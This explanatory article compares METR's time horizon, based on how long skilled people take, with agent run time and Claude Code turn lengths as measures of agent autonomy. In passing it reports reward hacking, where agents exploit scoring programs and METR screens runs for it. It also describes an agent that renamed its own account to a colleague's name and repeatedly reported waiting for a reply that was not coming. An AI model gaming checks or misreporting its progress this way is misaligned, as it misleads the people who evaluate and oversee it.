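# Human task duration and agent run time as measures of AI agent autonomy

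## Two ways of timing an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software. A person gives it a goal, and the model then works in a loop, writing some text, using a tool such as a command line or a file editor, and reading the result, until it has an answer or gets stuck. Programming is the main use so far. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls agents made through its public interface.

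People who want to know how much an agent can do alone often ask for a length of time, which can be measured in two ways. Human-expert task duration is the working time a skilled person needs to complete a task. Wall-clock run time is the time between the agent's start and its stop, including waiting. METR, a research organisation, rates agents by human-expert duration in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models. Anthropic has published run times for its coding agent, Claude Code. Both figures are given in minutes and hours, so it is easy to compare them as if they measured the same thing.

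### One task in every unit

In an invented example, an engineer asks an agent to fix a bug that makes an online shop refund the wrong amount of tax, and to write tests for the fix. The work would take a skilled engineer three hours. The agent takes 20 minutes, and its fix is just as good. The engineer spends half an hour reading the changes and then asks for a short note to go with them, which takes the agent another minute.

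| Unit | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-expert task duration | Working time a skilled person needs | 3 hours |
| Wall-clock run time | Time from the agent's start to its stop, waiting included | 20 minutes |
| Active run time | The part of the run in which the model writes text or a tool works | 17 minutes |
| Turn | The agent's work between a user's message and its stop or interruption | One of 20 minutes, one of 1 minute |
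| Session | The whole conversation, including the gaps between turns | 51 minutes |
| Tool call | One action through software, such as running a command or editing a file | 45 in the long turn |
| Token | The unit of text, often part of a word, that a model reads and writes | 24,000 written and 2.4 million read in the long turn |

The speed ratio is the human-expert duration divided by the run time. Here it is 180 minutes / 20 minutes = 9, so the agent is nine times as fast as the engineer on this task. The comparison only makes sense if both do the job equally well. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write in one go what a person would write in stages, and they look fewer things up.

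Some of the other units are hard to interpret. A session, for example, can last for days with hardly any work in it. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The mean session lasted 8.2 hours and the median 5.1 minutes. The agent spent 92.3% of all session time waiting for the next human message, while people were reading, thinking, typing, or away with the window still open.

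"Turn" can also mean a much smaller unit. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) use the word for a single round in which the model issues tool calls and gets the results back. If the model in the example responded 40 times, with tool calls in every response but the last, they would count 39 turns where the table has one. Zhu and colleagues call the longer stretch a "request". In their logs, the median request lasted 38 seconds and used two tool calls, and a 20-minute run with 45 calls would be in the top tenth for both duration and number of tool calls.

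Token counts for the same run can differ a hundredfold, depending on whether they include what the model reads. The model re-reads the conversation before each response, so the same text is counted many times. If the conversation averages 60,000 tokens, a model that writes 24,000 tokens over 40 responses reads 2.4 million. The *TraceLab* logs show 54.9 billion tokens read and 187 million written, a ratio of nearly 300 to 1. Caching avoids most of the work of re-reading, so a count that includes tokens read is a poor guide to effort or time.

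### Where the 20 minutes go

Run time is the sum of text generation, tool execution and waiting:

run time = (tokens written / tokens per second) + (calls to each tool × time per call, added up over all tools) + waiting

*Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) uses nearly the same formula, with a term for the short delay before a model produces its first token. In the example, that delay counts as waiting.

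At 50 tokens per second, generating 24,000 tokens takes 480 seconds, or 8 minutes. The 45 tool calls take 9 minutes, of which three runs of the test suite take 8 and the other 42 calls take 1. Forty 3-second delays before the first token add 2 minutes. The agent spends the remaining minute idle, waiting for the engineer to approve the installation of a software package. Generation and tool calls make up the 17 minutes of active run time. Dividing by that figure instead of the full 20 minutes would raise the speed ratio from 9 to 10.6, so anyone who quotes a ratio has to say which run time it uses.

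These invented numbers are close to real ones. Zhu and colleagues measured median speeds of 47 tokens per second for Claude and 34 for Codex, including the initial delay, which was about 3 seconds for Codex. They also found the same lopsided pattern among tools, with calls longer than a minute making up 4% of calls and 85% of tool time. You therefore can't tell much about how long an agent ran from knowing that it made 45 tool calls.

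The split of run time between generation and tools depends on the job. In the *TraceLab* logs, tools took about 60% of the time that agents spent on requests. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports 54–73% for the models it tested, and *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes one application, Pi-AutoR, that spent 90% of its time running experiments. By contrast, when Yuan and colleagues ran two open-weight models on five benchmarks, the model took 71–98% of the time. Their agents mostly read files, edited them and ran short commands, and a slow model accounts for most of the time in that sort of work.

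An agent's measured run time also depends on when timing starts. Before the agent starts work, a computer has to set up the isolated environment it will work in. In the coding tasks in *AgentCgroup* (2026), this setup took 31–48% of the total time, which timing from the model's first token would exclude.

### The same model at two speeds

A provider can change the run time without changing the model or the task. In February 2026 Anthropic began selling a "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6, which it described as producing output 2.5 times as fast as the regular version. Willison (2026), in *Claude*, a blog note from launch day, gave the price as six times the normal one. Anthropic has since moved the option to newer models, and a fast request to Opus 4.6 now runs at standard speed. Anthropic's current documentation, *Fast mode*, describes the mode as the same model in a faster configuration,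 with the same capabilities. The mode produces more tokens per second, but the delay before the first token stays about the same.

A bigger jump came in August. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, at up to 750 tokens per second, on chips from the company Cerebras. Here is the tax bug again at all three speeds, on the assumption that only generation gets faster:

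| Minutes | Standard | 2.5 times as fast | 14 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 8.0 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Tools | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Waiting | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Run time | 20.0 | 15.2 | 12.6 |
| Speed ratio | 9.0 | 11.8 | 14.3 |

The agent writes the same 24,000 tokens, makes the same 45 calls and produces the same fix in each column, and the engineer would still need three hours. The returns from faster generation diminish quickly, because even instant generation would leave 12 minutes of tools and waiting, giving a ratio of 15 between human time and agent run time.

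A test by the chipmaker fits this arithmetic. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) compared the two versions of the model on GDPval, a benchmark of professional office tasks, and found the fast one 5.6 times as fast from start to finish, with no loss of quality. If generation ran 14 times as fast throughout, that overall speedup implies that generation had taken up about 88% of the original run time. Cerebras has an interest in reporting a large speedup, but its figure is well below 14.

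Better models also shorten runs. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulated timings, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Treating longer run time as a sign of greater ability would rank these two models in the wrong order. METR does not publish exact run times because they vary too much with the provider and the setup.

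### Working hours and calendar hours

Human-expert duration counts only the hours an expert spends working. Suppose an engineer starts on the tax bug at four in the afternoon, stops at five, resumes at nine the next morning and finishes at eleven. The task's duration is three hours, although 19 hours of wall-clock time have passed.

The difference grows with longer units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, treats a one-month task as 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. A calendar month has about 720 hours, so an agent that runs day and night for a month runs 4.3 times as long as a person works in that month, before accounting for any difference in speed. If a speed ratio of 9 held for so large a job, the agent would finish a one-month task in under 19 hours. Headline writers can easily confuse "a month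 of work" with "a month of running", which are very different claims.

### What autonomy means without a clock

Neither clock measures autonomy as the people who define the term understand it. Robotics does have a definition with time in it: the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from that definition and drop the period. For them, autonomy is the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by what the user does:

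- As an operator, the user makes the plans and calls on the agent for help.
- As a collaborator, the user shares both the planning and the work with it.
- As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
- As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent hits an obstacle or needs consent for a consequential action.
- As an observer, the user can watch the agent or switch it off, and nothing else.

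*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, has since adopted these levels.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Suppose the engineer in the tax bug example has to approve all 45 tool calls, at 20 seconds each. Waiting time rises from 1 minute to 15, and the run grows from 20 minutes to 34. The agent now has less autonomy and a longer run time, while the human-expert duration is unchanged.

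Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, also leave time out. They list grading by human task time among the earlier approaches, and propose instead to score the code that surrounds the model, without running the agent. One group of scores covers impact, which includes what actions the agent can take and in what environment. The other covers oversight, which includes how freely its steps can unfold, whether it has to consult a human, and whether anyone can see what it is doing. An agent that can run any code, has full internet access and never consults its user scores high however long it runs.

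Raters can disagree about how to apply definitions like these. When three researchers scored ten applications by this method, their overall agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and only 0.30 on the question of what actions an agent can take. Cihon and colleagues also leave open whether an agent that asks for approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that asks at every mouse click. Measuring duration avoids such disputes, which probably explains much of its appeal.

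But a long run can also be a sign of trouble. When Yuan and colleagues ran the model Gemma on data-analysis tasks with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, it averaged 109 rounds of tool calls per task, against 18 with reasoning on. It got stuck in a loop and attempted 2,757 file edits, 95% of which failed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 rounds reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, before the agent had copied any code.

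## METR's time horizon: tasks timed by how long people take

An agent's time horizon is the task duration, measured by how long skilled people take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR checks whether the agent can do each task and ignores how long the agent takes. Wang and colleagues also separate the length a task requires from the length of any particular run, because repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80.

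### Timing the people

METR takes its tasks from three collections. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used RE-Bench (research engineering in machine learning), HCAST (a broader set of programming problems), and 66 new, much shorter tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) give "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as examples of the tasks. People and agents get the same instructions, and the same program scores their answers.

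A long task has to be one connected piece of work. METR explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

METR hires contractors, whom it calls baseliners, and times them doing the tasks as fast as they can. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. According to Nguyen and Fithian, a task typically gets about four attempts. METR keeps the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the nth root of the product of n times.

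Suppose four contractors try the tax bug from the previous section. Three of them fix it, in 1.5, 3 and 6 hours, and the fourth gives up after five. The task's duration is the cube root of 1.5 × 3 × 6 = 27, which is 3 hours. The ordinary average would be 3.5 hours, because it gives more weight to the slowest person. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, estimates in a note for METR (2026) that ordinary averages would make the durations about 25% longer across the suite. The fourth contractor's five hours don't count. Kwa says failed attempts are left out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

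Many of the durations are expert estimates. METR used them for 29% of the 228 tasks in the version that Nguyen and Fithian studied, because it had no valid human times for those tasks. Estimates are most common among the long tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

### From successes to a horizon

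METR then runs an agent several times on every task and fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian write METR's original formula like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the human-expert duration, and the logarithm on the left is natural. A higher α means a more capable agent. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, since each doubling of t lowers the left-hand side by β. The fit uses the α and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that variants of one problem don't dominate the result.

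To find a horizon, you choose a success rate and solve for t. At 50% the odds are even and the left-hand side is zero. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. So:

50% horizon = 2^(α / β)

80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.386) / β)

Suppose the fit for some agent gives α = 5.6 and β = 0.7, with t in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or 4 hours 16 minutes. Its 80% horizon is about 2^6.02, or 65 minutes. Other points on the same curve follow in the same way:

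| Human-expert duration | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 97% |
| 65 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours (the tax bug) | 59% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 50% |
| 17 hours | 20% |

The 80% horizon here is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which matches the rule of thumb that *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) draws from METR's early results.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. Suppose a new version of the agent solves many more of the very long tasks and does just as well as before on the short ones. The fitted curve flattens, perhaps to α = 3.6 and β = 0.4. The 50% horizon doubles to 512 minutes, but the 80% horizon drops from 65 minutes to 46, although the agent has not got worse at anything. Kwa warns of this effect and recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

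Nguyen and Fithian start from a variant METR had already tried, in which every agent has the same slope, β. It predicts results on held-out tasks better than the original does. But with a shared slope, every agent's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon. A chart of 80% horizons is then just the 50% chart moved down, so it can't show that one agent is more reliable than another.

Horizons at higher success rates are even harder to measure. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of durations, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero.

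The 50% is an average across tasks, and an agent's success rate on individual tasks can be far from it. In its first set of estimates, METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

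### What happens to the agent's own time

Each row of the data used in the fit records the agent, the task, the run, whether the run succeeded, and how long the task takes people. It does not include the length of the run, which Nguyen and Fithian say they ignore.

The agent's runs on the tax bug at three different speeds would all count as a success on a 180-minute task. A faster chip therefore can't directly raise an agent's time horizon.

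An agent's run time can affect its result indirectly, because METR limits the tokens and time for each run. A run that reaches either limit with the work unfinished will normally fail, so a slow agent could fail a task that it would have finished with another hour. RE-Bench also has its own wall-clock budgets, which are up to eight hours according to Wang and colleagues. METR tries to keep the limits from deciding the result, and checks after an evaluation whether the model had enough tokens.

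METR also searches the runs for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program without doing the task. Models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, people review them, and METR rescores them where necessary. An evaluation consists of about 1,000 runs, six for each task. In theory all the runs take about a day, but with restarts and reviews the process usually lasts at least one or two weeks.

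The agent in the table has a horizon of 256 minutes, but the horizon doesn't measure how long the agent runs. For a task at its horizon, it would need 28 minutes at a speed ratio of 9 and 85 minutes at a ratio of 3. On a task it can't do, it might keep going until it hits the limit.

### Whose three hours?

METR's task durations depend on which people it times. Its contractors start out knowing nothing about the code they have to work on. Professionals usually know their own projects well, so METR thinks its durations probably overestimate how long an expert would take to do similar work in an ordinary job. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could complete in two hours.

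Any comparison with run time depends heavily on whose time is measured. Suppose the three hours for the tax bug is a contractor's time, and the engineer who wrote the refund code would need only 45 minutes. An agent that takes 20 minutes is 9 times as fast as the contractor and 2.25 times as fast as the engineer. If the shop would otherwise have hired a freelancer, 9 is the relevant number. If the engineer was free to do it, the agent finishes 25 minutes sooner, but the engineer then spends half an hour reading the changes, so the job takes five minutes longer overall.

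Task times depend on skill as well as familiarity. Kwa says that top engineers, such as those at the AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners. A company that timed its own staff on the tasks would get shorter durations, and so a shorter horizon for the same agent.

Leaving out people's failed attempts, by contrast, shortens the estimated horizons. If somebody gives up on a task after five hours, that is some evidence that the task takes more than five hours, but METR doesn't count it in the average. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the failed attempts included and got horizons 28–47% longer.

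The same reanalysis tested how much differences in speed between people could affect the time horizons. Random errors in the human times partly cancel out over so many tasks, and including them widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. A systematic error would have a much larger effect. If METR's baseliners were all slower or faster than the people we care about, by as much as people ordinarily differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 12 hours could be anywhere from about 5 to about 28 hours.

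The growth rate is much more robust than the horizons themselves. If every human duration is twice what it should be, every agent's horizon is doubled too, but the time it takes for horizons to double stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Kwa likewise considers the long-run trend the important result of the original paper, and any particular model's horizon much less important.

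This protection only works if the error is about the same for short and long tasks. Kwa passes on a worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that a consistent error in guessing the length of long tasks would distort the growth METR measured in 2025, since most of those tasks have no human times. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have given its harder tasks to its stronger baseliners, though the public data can't settle this. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they really do.

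### Long for people, hard for agents?

The method also depends on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI agents too. This holds fairly well over METR's whole range of tasks. But when Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for the 26 AI models in the data, they found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's logarithmic chart.

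*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes exceptions, such as problems of spatial reasoning or everyday physics that are quick for a person but hard for a model, and jobs that would take a person extremely long but a model hardly any time. METR found in follow-up work that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, while horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through an interface, were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

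Even within programming, human time sometimes fails to predict a model's success. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, each with a price that should roughly reflect the hours it takes. OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, because they come with complete instructions and a program can check the answers. In the original paper, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically. So a 12-hour horizon describes success on 12-hour tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike many 12-hour tasks in an office.

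### The estimates, and the shortage of long tasks

In its January revision, Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also corrected the descriptions or human times of another 53. Many of the changes fixed tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The table shows some of the new estimates. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. The others come from the January revision.

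| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
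| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The January figures for the newer models are probably a little high. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its regularization, a part of the fit that limits extreme values, lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The revision changed some of these numbers a lot. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and the old GPT-4's fell by 35%. The models were the same, but METR had changed the tasks and, less importantly, the software that runs them. A time horizon depends on the set of tasks as well as the agent, and METR says the new suite measures a slightly different quantity.

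The growth rate depends on the period as well as the tasks. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months with both the old and new tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. For models since 2024, it was 109 days with the old tasks and 89 with the new ones. News reports in November 2026 gave the original chart's doubling time as about four months. That is close to the January revision's figure for models since 2023, but the original paper's headline figure was seven months.

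The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because the agent could do most of METR's tasks. To find the task length at which success falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that are too hard for the agent, and it had few left. Cotra says she doesn't take the 12 hours literally and describes the benchmark as nearly saturated. Even so, the estimate surprised her. In January she had forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be around 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40, and within weeks the best estimate was already half her central forecast.

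In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Mythos was the last model added before METR changed the task suite again.

METR published the replacement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, with results for newer public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, so frontier models have already reached the top of the range that Cotra thought likely for the end of the year.

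The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, so METR can measure these models. But most of the human times are now estimates. This is hard to avoid, because timing four people on a 40-hour task takes four working weeks of their combined time, and some of them will fail. It does make a figure of "a working week" less reliable than the one-hour and two-hour figures of 2025, which were based much more on timing real people.

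METR also added open-ended tasks that no program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models in one of these tasks had to design a new AI evaluation for METR's researchers to judge. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", where a year earlier models had been clearly below it. On another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

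Horizons seem to be much shorter on everyday work. Faisal reports an analysis by the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon on real work at about 9 minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave about 5 hours for Google and 11 hours for OpenAI, which are 33 and 41 times as long. The gap is probably there because the two sets of tasks are very different, as METR's own results on messy work would suggest, although the extrapolation could also account for some of it. Confusing human time with run time doesn't explain the gap, because Naam is comparing one horizon with another.

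### How people misread the chart

People have drawn sweeping conclusions from METR's chart. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who use it to argue that human-level AI is close, and chief executives who have changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* finds that many posts sharing the chart online say AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

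According to METR, an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do a professional's work for a day. A professional has knowledge of the job that the baseliner lacks, few jobs consist of programming tasks with checkable answers, and most involve dealing with other people. You also can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and a longer horizon may leave a person with fewer but harder problems to fix. To work out from a horizon how much time an agent saves, you would have to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, and checking the output.

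It is unclear what a very long time horizon would mean. Kwa gives the example of an AI with a three-year horizon. This could mean that the AI can replace someone who works on a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project alone. Kwa says there is no right answer, because every task in METR's suite at the time was self-contained and involved no interaction with people.

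An agent can complete some tasks longer than its horizon and fail at some shorter ones. The agent in the worked example has a horizon of just over 4 hours, but it succeeds on a fifth of tasks that take people 17 hours and fails on a fifth of those that take 65 minutes. Treating the horizon as the longest task an agent can complete is therefore also a mistake, though a smaller one. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes METR's figures, describes it that way before explaining the actual method.

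For measuring autonomy, the most important mistake is to read the time horizon as how long an agent can work by itself. According to The Star, *MIT Technology Review* called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", and FuturPulse's summary of that article, *Understanding the Most Misunderstood Graph in AI*, identifies this as the mistake. It's easy to make because "time horizon" sounds like a length of time into the future, the unit is hours, and METR itself introduces the method as a way to measure "autonomous capabilities".

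METR has repeatedly corrected the misreading that the time horizon is how long agents can act autonomously. In its answer to the first question listed on its chart's page, METR explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is. Kwa makes the same point in the first item of his list of limitations. He describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour, meaning work done one step after another, that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate.

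The size of the error depends on how much faster the agent works than people do. If Claude Opus 4.6 worked 9 times as fast as METR's baseliners, it would finish a 12-hour task in 80 minutes. At the same ratio, a later model would finish a task that takes people a working week in less than four and a half hours. Someone who expected 12-hour runs and found 80-minute ones in the logs might conclude that users were getting only a ninth of what the agent could do, even though it had completed a task at its time horizon.

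## Claude Code turn lengths: work timed by how long the agent runs

The best-known figures for how long agents run in everyday use come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and at the peak in January one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. METR had put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, but that figure is based on how long tasks take humans, not how long the agent runs. Comparing the two requires knowing how fast the agent works, so the gap alone doesn't show that people were using the agent for only a small part of what it could do.

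Anthropic drew on data from its public API and from Claude Code. The API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products, covers a wide variety of agents, but Anthropic can't reliably link one request to the next, so it could only study single tool calls. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, which is its own product. The turn lengths come only from interactive use of Claude Code, which is overwhelmingly programming.

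### What ends a turn

The clock starts when Claude begins working and stops when it finishes the task, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic had Claude sort through 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions to find out why Claude stopped or users interrupted it. Claude most often stopped itself to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

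The length of a turn depends partly on how often the model asks questions. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. You would otherwise expect the most complex tasks to have the longest turns.

Turn length also depends on the product's design. By default, users have to approve each of Claude Code's actions. A request for approval isn't one of the three events that end a turn in Anthropic's definition, so a request left unanswered for an hour would presumably make the turn an hour longer. Alders (2026), in the July blog post *Claude Code*, describes a version released on July 1 that gave users 60 seconds to answer when the agent asked for direction, and then carried on without them. Because a question no longer reliably stopped the agent, turns could get longer with no change in the model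 or the task.

Turns are even harder to compare between products. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on the same tasks and compared their tool calls, wall-clock time and tokens written. It excluded turns because Codex logged exactly one completed turn per session, however much work it did.

### Most turns are short

The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

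Anthropic points out that turn length rose smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. If turn length depended only on what the model could do, each release should have produced a jump. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving.

The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, and Anthropic used about 42 minutes in its comparison with METR. It gives two possible reasons for the fall: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returned from the holidays to more tightly defined tasks than their hobby projects. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reads the same chart as showing a rebound when Opus 4.6 came out, which would give model releases a larger role than Anthropic does.

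Anthropic's later reports measure things other than turn length. One from June 2026 counts the agent's actions. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, covers AI's share of Anthropic's research and development, the oversight of its agents, and its use of computing power. The closest match for newer turn lengths is Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code data from customers of Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. The *TraceLab* logs from Zhu and colleagues provide a third set of figures.

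| Length of a turn or request | Anthropic | Jellyfish Research | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 45 seconds | 1 minute | 38 seconds |
| 90th percentile | – | – | 6.4 minutes |
| 95th percentile | – | 8 minutes | – |
| 99th percentile | – | 27 minutes | 43.9 minutes |
| 99.9th percentile | 42 to over 45 minutes | 94 minutes | – |

The medians look very similar, but Jellyfish's is less informative than it seems. Its method counts in whole minutes and adds one, so it can't report a length under one minute.

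The long turns differ much more. Jellyfish's 94 minutes is about twice Anthropic's figure, but this doesn't show that turns doubled in length between January and the spring, because Jellyfish has different users and didn't separate interactive sessions from automated ones. Jellyfish also says new models increase how long agents can run. Its 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after release, but by late April it had settled near 90 minutes, within the 70 to 100 minutes it reports for Opus 4.6. The early peak may have come from people trying out a new model.

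In the *TraceLab* logs, 1% of requests lasted at least 43.9 minutes, while only about 0.1% of turns in Anthropic's data lasted that long. The two datasets define duration similarly. *TraceLab* measures from the user's message to the agent's last output before the next request, including the time tools take, according to the project's website, the SyFI Trace Atlas. The gap is most likely due to who the users were, since the *TraceLab* developers recorded their own research work, which includes building systems and running experiments on them.

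The median is a poor guide to where the agents' time goes. The average request in the logs lasted 4.3 minutes, nearly seven times the median. The half of requests that took 38 seconds or less account for at most 7% of the agents' total run time.

### Why a longer turn may not mean more autonomy

Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy because several changes affect it at once. More capable models can shorten turns by doing the same work faster. Turns also get shorter when the main agent starts subagents to work on parts of a job at the same time, while more ambitious tasks make them longer. The mix of users is changing too, and Anthropic can't separate these effects in its data.

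An increase in the agent's speed can completely offset the effect of longer tasks on turn length. Suppose an engineer used to give the agent tasks that would take a person three hours, and the agent worked nine times as fast as a person, finishing in 20 minutes. A year later, the tasks would take a person six hours, and the agent works 18 times as fast as a person. The turns still last 20 minutes, even though the agent now does twice as much in each one.

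Supervision can also shorten turns for the users who give the agent the most freedom, so turn length can understate autonomy. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, and each interruption ends a turn early. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

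Some long turns contain very little work. Jellyfish Research looked at a small sample of the longest turns and found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated testing and release process. Another was running a scheduled check every ten minutes and producing nothing.

Jellyfish nevertheless argues that long turns are especially productive, though they were probably less productive than short ones per minute of run time. The longest 0.1% of turns produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) per turn as the shortest 90%, but they lasted at least 94 minutes, while a typical short turn lasts about a minute.

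### Counting actions instead

Counting an agent's actions avoids some of these problems. The number of tool calls in a run doesn't change when the chip is faster or the user takes a break.

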